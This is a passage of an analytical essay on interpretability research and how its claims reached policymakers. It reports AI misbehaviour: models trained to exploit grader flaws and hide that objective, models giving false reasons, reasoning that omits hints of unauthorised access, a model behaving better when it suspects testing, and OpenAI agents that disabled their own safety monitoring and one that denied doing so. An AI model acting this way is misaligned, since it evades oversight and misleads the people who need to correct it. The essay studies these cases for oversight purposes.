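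Méloux and colleagues similarly ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model whose weights they had randomised. They found several patterns of activity that correlated significantly with whether a sentence was positive, and a probe could also predict the sentiment. They also collected earlier reports in which nearly every popular method, including sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, produced plausible explanations of random networks.

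A simple way to reduce false discoveries is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and count only what the trained network adds beyond it. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. It is a good check, but Méloux and colleagues call it "a very low bar".

Some researchers think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same recordings. Suppose a model approves a loan application only if it mentions a salary, and every application in the sample that mentions a salary also mentions an employer. "The model looks for a salary" and "the model looks for an employer" then fit the sample equally well. More data of the same kind won't help, because only an application that mentions one without the other could show which explanation is wrong. Statisticians call such explanations non-identifiable.

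A list of tidy features is poor evidence that researchers have understood a model, since they could have got a similar list from a model with nothing to understand. This doesn't mean the features of trained networks are false.

### Labels that language models write and mark

A set of 16,384 features, with the passages that activate them, is too much for people to read through, so researchers use language models to label the features. Kim and colleagues had three models describe each feature and scored every description by how well it distinguished passages that activated the feature from passages that didn't. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a third of the descriptions and also did most of the scoring.

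Three human experts then reviewed the features using software Kim's team built. They judged 45% to 51% of the features to be well explained. Most of the rest, 43% to 46% of all the features, were noisy, meaning that the passages had no pattern in common. A language model asked to describe 20 unrelated passages will still produce a description.

Those percentages are rough. In sessions of about two hours, each expert gave a final verdict by hand on only 85 to 106 features, and a classifier extended their judgements to the other 16,000 or so. Kim's team checked the results against 233 features that one of them had labelled with an AI's help. Of the noisy features in that set, a system using only the automatic scores passed 58% as well explained and caught only 10%. The experts' sessions caught 67% to 87%, but also rejected more of the good explanations. The evidence that the automatic scores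 are too lenient is stronger than the evidence for the figure of about half.

The order in which people read the material may also matter. One expert read the models' descriptions before the passages and later had to reverse three judgements. The other two formed their own view from the passages first and didn't have this problem.

### Switching a feature off

A researcher who thinks a feature drives some behaviour can set that feature to zero and see whether the behaviour changes. Being able to run this test is the big advantage of access to a model's internals. But researchers usually choose which features to test by how well they correlate with the behaviour, and correlation is a poor guide to which features cause it.

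In an example from Guo, Li and Chen (2026), *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, a model completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a standard statistical method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making the answer less likely. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, but their overall results show the same pattern. They compared two ways of predicting whether removing a feature would raise or lower an answer's probability. The gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the model, gave the right direction in 91–97% of cases. Probes did so in only 17–35%, perhaps partly because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change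 when the feature is active earlier.

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a real effect. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) trained language models on simulated office logs to flag days when a worker might be stealing files. An explanation of such a flag lists features that are more active on days of misuse, but this difference doesn't by itself show that the features "encode insider behaviour".

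Angdembay removed five of the features, and the model's predictions of what workers did on days of misuse got worse, so the model was using them. Angdembay then controlled for the effect of removing five other common features and compared days of misuse with ordinary days. Removing the original five had worsened predictions more on ordinary days, so those features helped the model predict office work in general.

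In another set of logs, the five selected features were active on only 14 of the 73 days of misuse that Angdembay had held out for testing, and those days came from two workers. Comparing the offenders with a different group of colleagues changed many of the features selected. American lenders also have to choose whether to compare a refused applicant with all applicants or with those who were narrowly accepted, but the regulator has told them which comparisons it accepts.

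Angdembay's main result concerns the control, a change to the model that should be as similar as possible to removing the chosen features but leaves them alone. There are two standard ways to measure this similarity. Angdembay estimated how far a researcher would have to shift the measure, in the least favourable direction, to make the effect disappear. In 33 of 34 runs on seven models, the required shift was at most 18% of the distance between the two standard measures. Random shifts of the same size left most of the effect in place. So a researcher who picks a measure with no result in mind will probably be all right, but one who wants a particular result has a good chance of finding a measure that produces it. Angdembay recommends choosing the measure before seeing any results.

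### From features to circuits

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as identifying the features and then working out how they interact to produce an output. For the sentence about Turkey, the result might be a diagram in which a "Turkey" feature and a "language" feature both feed a "say Turkish" feature.

Such a diagram can leave out parts that matter. Méloux and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed the components they had identified as important and the model's behaviour didn't change, because other parts of the model took over. The diagram correctly showed one route to the answer but wrongly implied that it was the only one.

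A model's weights can also show connections that do nothing. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) recall in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that many of the links between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the linked features were never active together. They suspect that these links are a side effect of squeezing many features into limited space. Someone who described the model from its weights alone could therefore write a sensible sentence about a connection that never operates.

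### Three explanations of one small network

Interpretability researchers sometimes study networks small enough to test on every possible input. One popular task uses the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. There are only 14,400 pairs, and trained networks get nearly all of them right.

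In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda concluded that the network combines two rearrangements by turning each into a matrix, or grid of numbers, and multiplying the matrices. This works because the matrices combine in the same way as the rearrangements do, which mathematicians have long known.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on the same task and reported that they use a different method. They said the network sorts rearrangements into sets, such as all those that move the first object to third place. If one rearrangement moves the first object to third place and the next moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the combined rearrangement must move the first object to fifth. With enough clues like this, only one answer is possible. They described their work as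 a complete reverse engineering of the network.

Wilson Wu and colleagues then found structure that both accounts had missed. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), they also applied a much stricter test, which Jason Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier that year in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers turn an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network gets at least a certain share of answers right. A better explanation lets them guarantee a higher share without checking every pair. Wu and colleagues could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, but they couldn't get a useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone.

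By the same test, the newest explanation is incomplete for the other 55%. Each team had looked carefully, had evidence from inside the network and knew exactly what task the network was performing. Large language models are harder to explain because they are larger than these networks and because people often don't know what task a given part is performing.

### The dispute about single neurons

For years, courses and papers have taught that a single neuron mixes unrelated concepts. The famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron. Sparse autoencoders became popular for separating these concepts. Turner and colleagues still gave this standard account in August 2026.

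In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire publicly changed his mind about the original example of superposition, which he and Chris Olah had found in 2019 in an image model called InceptionV1. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, and they thought the network was storing the feature there. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons, so the network wasn't using it to store anything. It was the only example he and Olah published, and Cammarata knows of none from anyone else.

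Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, his project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model interpretable. He attributes the difference to better tools and modern models.

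The 90% figure deserves some caution, mostly for reasons Cammarata gives. It comes from preliminary audits and depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what counts as one job. Cammarata didn't want to give a single score, but added one because early reviewers "felt unanchored without even a rough number". People will probably repeat the number more often than the caveats.

Goodfire benefits from good news about interpretability, but its technical paper includes tests that other people can repeat. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in part of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.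 This is an easy test, because a description like "European cities" would do well even if the neuron responded only to capital cities. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix concepts.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A list of the passages that activate one neuron in a Llama model would look like a muddle of hacking and scripture, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John", for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The older automatic description of this neuron didn't mention John.

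This partly reconciles the two sides. A neuron can respond to unrelated things and still do one job, and the early studies mostly looked at what neurons responded to. Linsefors (2026) suggests a further compromise in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting models to pack extra concepts into the residual stream, the shared channel that carries information between layers, but not into the neurons, where the packing would cause too much noise.

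*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), used 23 open models to test Goodfire's claim about weak activity. It measured how many neurons each model needs at each token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold because larger models have many more neurons. A person trying to explain one prediction therefore has about twenty times as many neurons to read in the largest model, although the smaller share makes large models sound easier to understand.

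The evidence now favours the view that most neurons are readable when they are strongly active. Earlier in 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reported that neurons describe a model's activity as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. If that holds up, researchers can avoid the autoencoder and the errors it introduces, though they will still need to label neurons and test what they do. Awkwardly, the old account lasted a long time with little evidence from its best-known example. It offered a diagram, a satisfying reason and a clear choice of which tool to build next.

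### Audits with a planted answer

The best evidence for interpretability comes from exercises in which some people hide something in a model and others try to find it. In one at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders that companies use in training, including by exploiting the graders' known mistakes. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three found the hidden objective.

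The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The team that failed could only talk to the model. This is strong evidence that access to the weights and data helps auditors, but weaker evidence that the autoencoders helped, because a team could have found the answer in the training data, which included documents about the graders' mistakes.

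Examining neurons may also help test explanations of models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of altered models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours trained into the altered models. They also studied models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The wrong answers of such a model would have reassured a regulator who only asked it questions.

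### When models don't explain themselves

An auditor can also ask a model why it made a decision. If that works, an interpretability tool may appear to help when it only repeats what the model would have said if asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes this from cases where the tool adds information.

Researchers trained 720 copies of a small Google model, each with its own hidden rule for making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car or violate a safety policy. Each rule used between one and four of the ten facts in the input. Some models learned to give their true reasons, some got no training in explanation, and some learned to give a confident false reason based on other facts. For instance, a model in the last group might violate the policy when oversight was low and logging was off, but claim it did so because the user was unauthorised.

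An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, and sometimes the output of one tool, and then predicted the model's other decisions. The table gives its average accuracy in percent.

| What the auditor saw besides the ten decisions | Model gives true reasons | Model not trained to explain | Model gives false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
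| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Asking the model for its reasons helped the auditor more than any tool when the model was honest, but made the auditor do slightly worse than with no help when it wasn't. Relevance patching, a gradient-based method, added about four to six points regardless of what the model had learned to say. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

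Zhong and colleagues also worked out why. Whether a fact was part of the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, but about 2% or less of the variation in scores from other kinds of tool. Some of those tools' scores mostly reflected which fact was being tested, so the tools could correctly detect that the model was representing the user's trust score although the trust score had no influence on the decision. An auditor who wrote "the model considers the user's trust score" would have misstated the rule, even though the activations did represent the trust score.

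The gains from relevance patching are modest as well. A simple program that used only the fact that the rules were decision trees, and nothing from inside the model, scored 78.5% on the models that gave false reasons, almost the same as relevance patching. When the rules used four facts, every method scored around 57–61%, not much better than guessing.

Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that struggle on this test are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing a real model. This is reasonable but not certain, because a two-billion-parameter model briefly trained to follow a rule may differ from a large one that developed a goal over months. The auditor also already knew the ten facts to choose from. The teams in Anthropic's exercise had no such list, and a method for finding ideas to follow up may be more useful in that situation than one that measures the importance of known facts.

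### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and oversight would be much easier if that text were complete. The usual test is to add a hint to a question and check whether the reasoning mentions it when the model uses it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and picked out the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning justified the answer in some other way.

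One of the hints implied that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the kind of thing an overseer would most want to know. Claude mentioned this hint 41% of the time and R1 mentioned it 19% of the time.

These models date from early 2025, and their rates don't carry over to current ones. The latest comparisons suggest the problem is getting worse in at least one respect. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported on 3 December that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, now gives more weight to safety uses that could prove useful within about 18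 months, including ways of detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes a method that could be used to test explanations of language models. It identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so, and the team used it to find reasoning that never appeared in the output.

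A model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps may still write them out faithfully when it does show them. But the researchers in the hint experiments could detect omissions because they had planted the hint and knew to look for it. An overseer reading the reasoning behind an ordinary answer doesn't know what might be missing. When the argument looks complete, the overseer is in the same position as the volunteers who noticed contradictions quite often but missing steps much less often.

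## How interpretability claims reached lawmakers

Lawmakers hear about interpretability from companies, investors and campaigners, usually in a sentence or two, and few read the research itself. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told politicians in Britain and the United States that the AI industry had solved the problem of seeing inside its models. The claim was false, as two people involved later conceded.

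### A sentence sent to two governments

Andreessen Horowitz sent written evidence to the UK House of Lords' 2023 inquiry into large language models. The firm acknowledged that people who want safety rules often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, but told the Lords that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue".

In early November the firm made the same claim in an open letter to President Biden, who had just signed an executive order on testing AI models. The signatories included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and John Carmack, the programmer best known for the video game *Doom*. According to the Press Herald, the heads of the software company Replit and the online shopping company Shopify also signed, as did Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral.

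Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, then gave the US Senate a version of the claim under his own name. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum on 6 December, he wrote that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". He did not name any paper, method or company.

Casado's argument depended on the claim that the black box problem had been solved. He wanted senators to leave open-source AI alone, arguing that thousands or even millions of people inspect open code for flaws, which in his view "makes overbearing regulations unnecessary". This is a reasonable defence of ordinary software, which programmers can read. But a language model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and publishing them doesn't make them readable. If the black box problem is unsolved, volunteers can't do the checking that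 Casado relied on. A senator who believed it was solved had no reason to ask who would check the models.

The firm seems to have worked from a template. Its submission to the Lords, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, shares long passages with Casado's statement, but names Britain instead of America as the "technological beacon" that must not fall behind China. The sentence about the black box is worded slightly differently in the two documents, so somebody worked on it more than once without correcting it.

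The blog Astral Codex Ten objected in February 2024 that no AI researcher would support the claim, in a passage quoted in Scene Wiki's *A16Z*. But LeCun, a leading AI researcher, had signed the letter to Biden. Carmack later explained that he hadn't proofread the letter, so his signature was not independent confirmation of the claim. Both he and Casado admitted that the claim was false.

*Lies and deception*, a 2024 article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reports that Google DeepMind's head of mechanistic interpretability called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Casado still had the letter pinned to the top of his Twitter profile months after retracting the claim, and neither he nor the firm responded to the writers' request for comment. The article calls the claim a lie. The claim was certainly false, but Casado's retraction in 2024 doesn't show what he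 believed in 2023. He and his colleagues may have read an exaggerated headline and not investigated further.

### What the Lords concluded

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee treated interpretability as an unsolved problem. Its 2024 inquiry report, *Large language models and generative AI*, describes the process by which a model reaches an answer as a "black box", because people cannot always trace how an input leads to an output, and adds that efforts to improve this are under way. The committee sensibly thought some improvement in interpretability within three years was highly likely. It listed the difficulty of interpreting models among the reasons it was unclear how soon anyone should use them in critical infrastructure.

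The committee was well placed to resist the claim. It heard from 41 expert witnesses, received more than 900 pages of written evidence and had an Oxford professor of computer science as its adviser. It cited six organisations, including Google and Microsoft, for its list of the models' weaknesses. Those two companies stood to gain at least as much as Andreessen Horowitz from telling Parliament that the black box problem had been solved.

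The committee did use other parts of the firm's evidence, including a warning that big AI companies must not be allowed to form "a government-protected cartel" because of speculative claims about risk. It concluded that the danger of regulatory capture was "real and growing". By regulatory capture it meant rules that come to serve a few companies instead of the public. It thought this could happen through lobbying, or because officials without technical knowledge depend on a small pool of private experts. Such officials would also struggle to notice when a technical problem described to them as solved was still open.

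The committee recommended that the government make market competition an explicit aim and avoid stifling low-risk open models, which would have pleased Andreessen Horowitz. But others, including the AI company Stability AI, had asked for similar things. The committee also wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, and called it naive to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. On this evidence, the sentence about the black box had no effect on the committee's conclusions.

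It is harder to tell whether the claim influenced anyone in Washington. Biden had already signed his order when the letter arrived, and senators who read Casado's statement, unlike the Lords committee, did not have to publish a response.

The 2024 fight over SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI, shows how a disputed claim can spread among politicians. Several members of Congress wrote to the governor that the bill would force companies to follow voluntary federal guidance that did not yet exist. One of the bill's sponsors replied that the guidance did exist and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. According to *Lies and deception*, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited the members' letter approvingly when she came out against the bill. OpenAI then cited the opposition of Pelosi and the other members in a letter of its own. The objection had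 gained prominent supporters but no new evidence. The sponsor had an interest too, but anyone could have settled the matter by reading the bill.

### Whether Anthropic's research was to blame

In May 2024, just after Anthropic published a paper that applied sparse autoencoders to one of its large commercial models, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper blamed the company for part of this. He praised the experiments but accused Anthropic of overselling them with broad statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". He complained that its papers did not go through peer review, that its staff promoted each one as a breakthrough, and that the new one did not cite earlier work on interpretability illusions, such as Bolukbasi's study of BERT. He said this publicity "seems to have led" to Andreessen Horowitz's claim, and he had begun to wonder whether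 the research served mainly to make the company look safe.

The dates make the link to the Lords evidence doubtful. Anthropic published its first prominent paper on sparse autoencoders in October 2023. According to the inquiry's web page, the UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the committee stopped accepting evidence on 5 September. If Andreessen Horowitz met that deadline, it made the claim about a month before the paper appeared and could not have got the idea from it. The committee numbered the firm's submission 114 out of at least 120, so it may have arrived late, but the date is unclear.

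Casado's Senate statement and the letter to Biden both came after the October paper, so the paper could have encouraged the firm to repeat the claim. But the paper studied a single-layer model, far smaller than any commercial chatbot, and nobody who read even the summary could have thought it solved the problem for large models. Earlier research did not support the claim either. The OpenAI project that Cammarata worked on had found hardly any interpretable neurons that May.

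Several people objected to Casper's charge at the time. One blamed only the investor, replying that Anthropic's researchers had been clear that interpretability was far from solved. In the new paper, the team conceded that it was unclear whether they were measuring what really mattered. Another reader said more bluntly that the investors had lied to governments and had not been misled by Anthropic's enthusiasm.

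The first of these critics also quoted Anthropic's Chris Olah, who told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". The quotation was meant to show restraint, but a legislator with ten minutes for the subject would probably remember the claim about the roadblock better than the caveat before it.

Casper accepted most of the criticism. He agreed that Olah and his colleagues had carefully stated what remained to be done, but he still thought that statements like theirs contributed to the misconception. He asked researchers to write defensively, so that hostile readers would have less to misuse, and admitted that this was an annoying request.

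Casper's evidence that Anthropic's paper had disappointed is weaker than it sounds. He had published ten predictions about it beforehand, each with a probability *p*. The paper gained 1 − *p* points for each prediction it fulfilled and lost *p* points for each it didn't. It fulfilled three and scored −0.74. The score equals 3 minus the sum of the probabilities, so he had expected 3.74 successes on average. The three predictions it fulfilled were exactly those he had thought more likely than not.

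Casper's complaint about what the paper left out is more persuasive. The paper showed that researchers could change the model's behaviour by turning features up or down, but they chose the examples after seeing which features they had. Casper wanted them to start with a list of changes someone else had chosen, then compare their method with others that make the same changes with fewer resources. Without that comparison, an outsider can't tell whether the method is useful.

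Most of the blame seems to belong to Andreessen Horowitz, which turned "some progress" into "resolved" and had a commercial reason to do so. But the exchange also shows why accuracy in a technical paper may not be enough, since the people who carry a finding to lawmakers will leave out inconvenient caveats.

### A brain scan for AI

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took nearly the opposite position from the investors. He told a general audience that AI developers do not understand how their models work, and argued that they need to before the models become much more powerful. He thought the technology's progress was unstoppable but that people could still steer it. He hoped interpretability would become something like an MRI scan for AI that would show whether a model was inclined to deceive people or seek power. Anthropic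 aimed to be able to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

Comparing interpretability to an MRI scan is easy to grasp but makes the method sound more reliable than it is. Radiologists can recognise a tumour on a scan because hospitals have scanned enormous numbers of patients and later operated on many of them, which showed what the images meant. Nobody has a comparable record of AI models that turned out to be dangerous. Researchers have made a small start on one with exercises in which some plant a hidden objective in a model for others to find. MRI can also mislead, as when a scan of a dead salmon seemed to show its brain responding to photographs.

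Amodei said the scan was an aim, but a reader of the essay could still remember only the scanner and the date, and decide that rules can wait until 2027.

Google DeepMind had become less hopeful about the main tool, sparse autoencoders, a month earlier. In March 2025, its interpretability team announced that it would do less work on them after simple probes proved better at detecting harmful requests. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. The usual weakness of probes hardly matters to a company that only wants to detect dangerous requests. Nanda wanted a portfolio of methods that would each add some confidence.

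In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott attacked the whole approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that years of work had produced little insight into how AI systems behave, because the systems are too complex to reduce to an explanation a person could follow. They recommended studying models from the top down, starting with broad patterns in their activity instead of single neurons and circuits. Hendrycks is not a neutral judge, because he has helped develop such methods.

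Their pessimism has some support, since three teams explained the same small networks in three different ways. The feed-ranking experiment lends some support to the top-down approach, because people predicted what neural networks would do well from a single idea. But such ideas tend to fail in the unusual cases that matter most to an overseer.

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University who works on interpretability, answered the sceptics the same year. I think the best reason to continue this research is that nobody can test a model on every possible input. A company can try a million prompts and still miss the one that triggers bad behaviour. If researchers knew which internal parts produced the behaviour, they might predict it for prompts nobody had tried. So far they have given such guarantees only for very small networks, and Hendrycks and Hiscott would say that the method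 will never get much further.

A legislator following interpretability research would have had a confusing three years. One leading laboratory moved away from sparse autoencoders in 2025, and other researchers returned to single neurons in 2026. Such changes are normal in research, but a law written around any one of these methods would probably have been out of date before it took effect.

### What companies now tell the public

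AI companies publish a report, often called a system card, with each major model, and some now include findings about the model's internal activity. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In safety tests, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so it may have been behaving well because it thought someone was watching. When researchers weakened the internal activity associated with this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

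This finding made the model look worse, or at least made its good test results less reassuring. Companies have little reason to invent such findings, so it deserves more trust than a finding that a model is safe. It also gave regulators information that ordinary tests could not have provided. But nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment, because the company keeps the model's weights secret. And because a system card includes only what the company chooses to report, readers could not know whether the researchers had looked for other problems and left them out.

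Companies also have to explain incidents, often before they understand them. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its AI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026), the company suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were trying too hard to finish their tasks, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

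Over-persistence would be a reassuring explanation if it were right, since an agent that is merely too persistent sounds easier to fix than one that aims to escape supervision. It fits the weakened monitoring fairly well, as an agent might treat monitoring as one more obstacle, but it fits the false denial less well. The denial could still be innocent, because models often give wrong accounts of what they have done, but that second explanation would need its own evidence.

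OpenAI can test the idea much better than outsiders can. If over-persistence is the cause, agents should interfere with monitoring mainly when it gets in the way of a task. The company could run agents many times with monitoring that gets in the way and with monitoring that doesn't, then compare the results. It could also look inside the model, but based on tests of current tools, I expect the repeated runs to give a clearer answer.

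OpenAI gave regulators a reason to ask for these tests by admitting that it did not know. The streaming agencies in China had similar doubts about their own explanations but kept those doubts from the people who relied on the explanations. The word "benign" may still have led some readers to stop worrying, although ABC News described what the agents did in its headline and gave the benign interpretation only in the article.

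## Proposed rules for reporting interpretability findings

American lenders must tell a refused applicant the specific reasons, but AI companies have far more freedom in how they describe what they found inside a model. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that the EU's AI Act expects human overseers to "correctly interpret" a system's output but sets no standard of accuracy and no method of checking. In 2026 several groups of interpretability researchers proposed reporting rules. Most of these concern wording, because even a careful experiment can be summarized in a sentence that misleads people who read nothing else.

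### How much of the model the search covered

Barez and colleagues want every report to state what fraction of a model's behaviours, features or computations the team examined, which tools it used and what those tools tend to miss. They imagine a team that examines 30% of the model's computations and reports "we found no deception circuit", though there could be one in the other 70%.

With a few assumptions, one can calculate how reassuring a search like this should be. Suppose a model of this kind has a 10% chance of containing a deception circuit, and that the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in the model. Suppose also that the team's method detects 80% of the circuits in the part it examines and never raises a false alarm.

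In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such models, 100 have a deception circuit. The circuit lies in the examined part of 30 of these models, and the team finds it in 24. The team misses the other 76 circuits and finds nothing in the 900 models without one. It therefore reports "none found" for 976 models, of which 76, or 7.8%, have a deception circuit.

In general, if *p* is the initial probability, *c* the coverage and *d* the detection rate, the probability that a circuit exists after the team has found none is

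*p*(1 − *cd*) / [*p*(1 − *cd*) + (1 − *p*)]

With 30% coverage, this is 0.1 × 0.76 / (0.1 × 0.76 + 0.9) = 0.076 / 0.976, or about 7.8%. With 90% coverage, it is 0.1 × 0.28 / (0.1 × 0.28 + 0.9) = 0.028 / 0.928, or about 3%.

| Share of the model examined | Circuits missed, out of 100 | Chance of a circuit when the team finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10% |
| 30% | 76 | 7.8% |
| 90% | 28 | 3.0% |
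| 100% | 20 | 2.2% |

Searching 30% of the model only lowers the probability from 10% to 7.8%. Even a method that never missed a circuit in the examined part would only lower it to 7.2%.

The assumption of equal chances is the weakest. A sensible team would start with the parts it thought most suspicious. If the 30% it examined had a 60% chance of containing the circuit, the probability that the circuit exists would be 5.5% after the search. But Barez and colleagues warn that a capable model might learn to spread its computations out or otherwise resist analysis. If that cut the 60% chance to 10%, the probability would be 9.3%.

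The initial 10% is also invented, and someone who started at 50% would still be at 43% after the search. A report can't settle the starting probability for its readers, but it can give them the coverage and the detection rate to use with their own.

| Misleading | Accurate |
|---|---|
| We found no deception circuit. | We examined 30% of the model's computations and found no deception circuit there. In tests, our method found 80% of the circuits that we had planted. We did not examine the other 70%. |

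Both versions are true, but a busy official could easily take the one on the left to mean that the model has no such circuit.

Coverage is hard to measure as a percentage, and Barez and colleagues simply assume in their example that the team can do it. One measure they describe replaces part of the model's activity with a reconstruction, such as a sparse autoencoder's, and checks how much of the model's performance remains. Suppose the model's prediction error is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with that part switched off and 2.4 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction has recovered 7.6 of the 8.0 points, or 95%. But a circuit that runs on one prompt in 10,000 hardly affects the average error, so the reconstruction could omit it and still score 95%. A company that reported this as "95% coverage" would mislead readers, because the score measures average performance and can miss rarely used circuits.

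A report should also say whether the team searched the model itself or only a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, which may lack a mechanism that the model has. Even a tool that reads the model directly can lose information. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) includes a theorem that two internal states must differ if a probe gives different readings for them, but may still differ if the readings are the same. A thermometer that shows only whole degrees, for example, can give the same reading in two rooms with slightly different temperatures. A probe's failure to find something therefore proves absence only if the probe loses none of the information it reads.

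### Causal words and rival explanations

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose matching the strength of a claim to the kind of experiment behind it. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme, which separates observing that two things go together, changing one to see its effect on the other, and working out what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

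| What the researchers did | What they can write | What they can't write yet |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted refusals from the activity in one layer | Activity in this layer predicts refusals | This layer computes refusal |
| Changed that activity and counted refusals | Changing this activity changes how often the model refuses the prompts we tested | This is the refusal mechanism |
| Worked out what the change would have done in one case where the model gave in | With this change, the model would have refused this request | The same change would work on other requests |

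The word "the" in "the refusal mechanism" implies that there is only one, and the experiment can't show that.

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often researchers overstate their results in this way. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, label them under human supervision. It labelled 53.5% of the claims as open to a stronger reading than the method justified, and the rate was the same in abstracts as elsewhere. This figure is uncertain, because when seven AI models later labelled the same claims under fixed instructions, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 42%.

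The rules are also inconsistent about the common word "encodes". The labelling instructions class it as one of the strongest claims a researcher can make, but the checklist at the end of the same paper classes "X encodes Y" as mere association. Without a consistent definition, a legislator is unlikely to know what the word means in a reported finding.

Joshi's team labeled a claim at full strength even if it included a "may", because they wanted to know what a policymaker could take away from skimming the paper. They stress that the result is about wording and doesn't show that the findings are untrustworthy.

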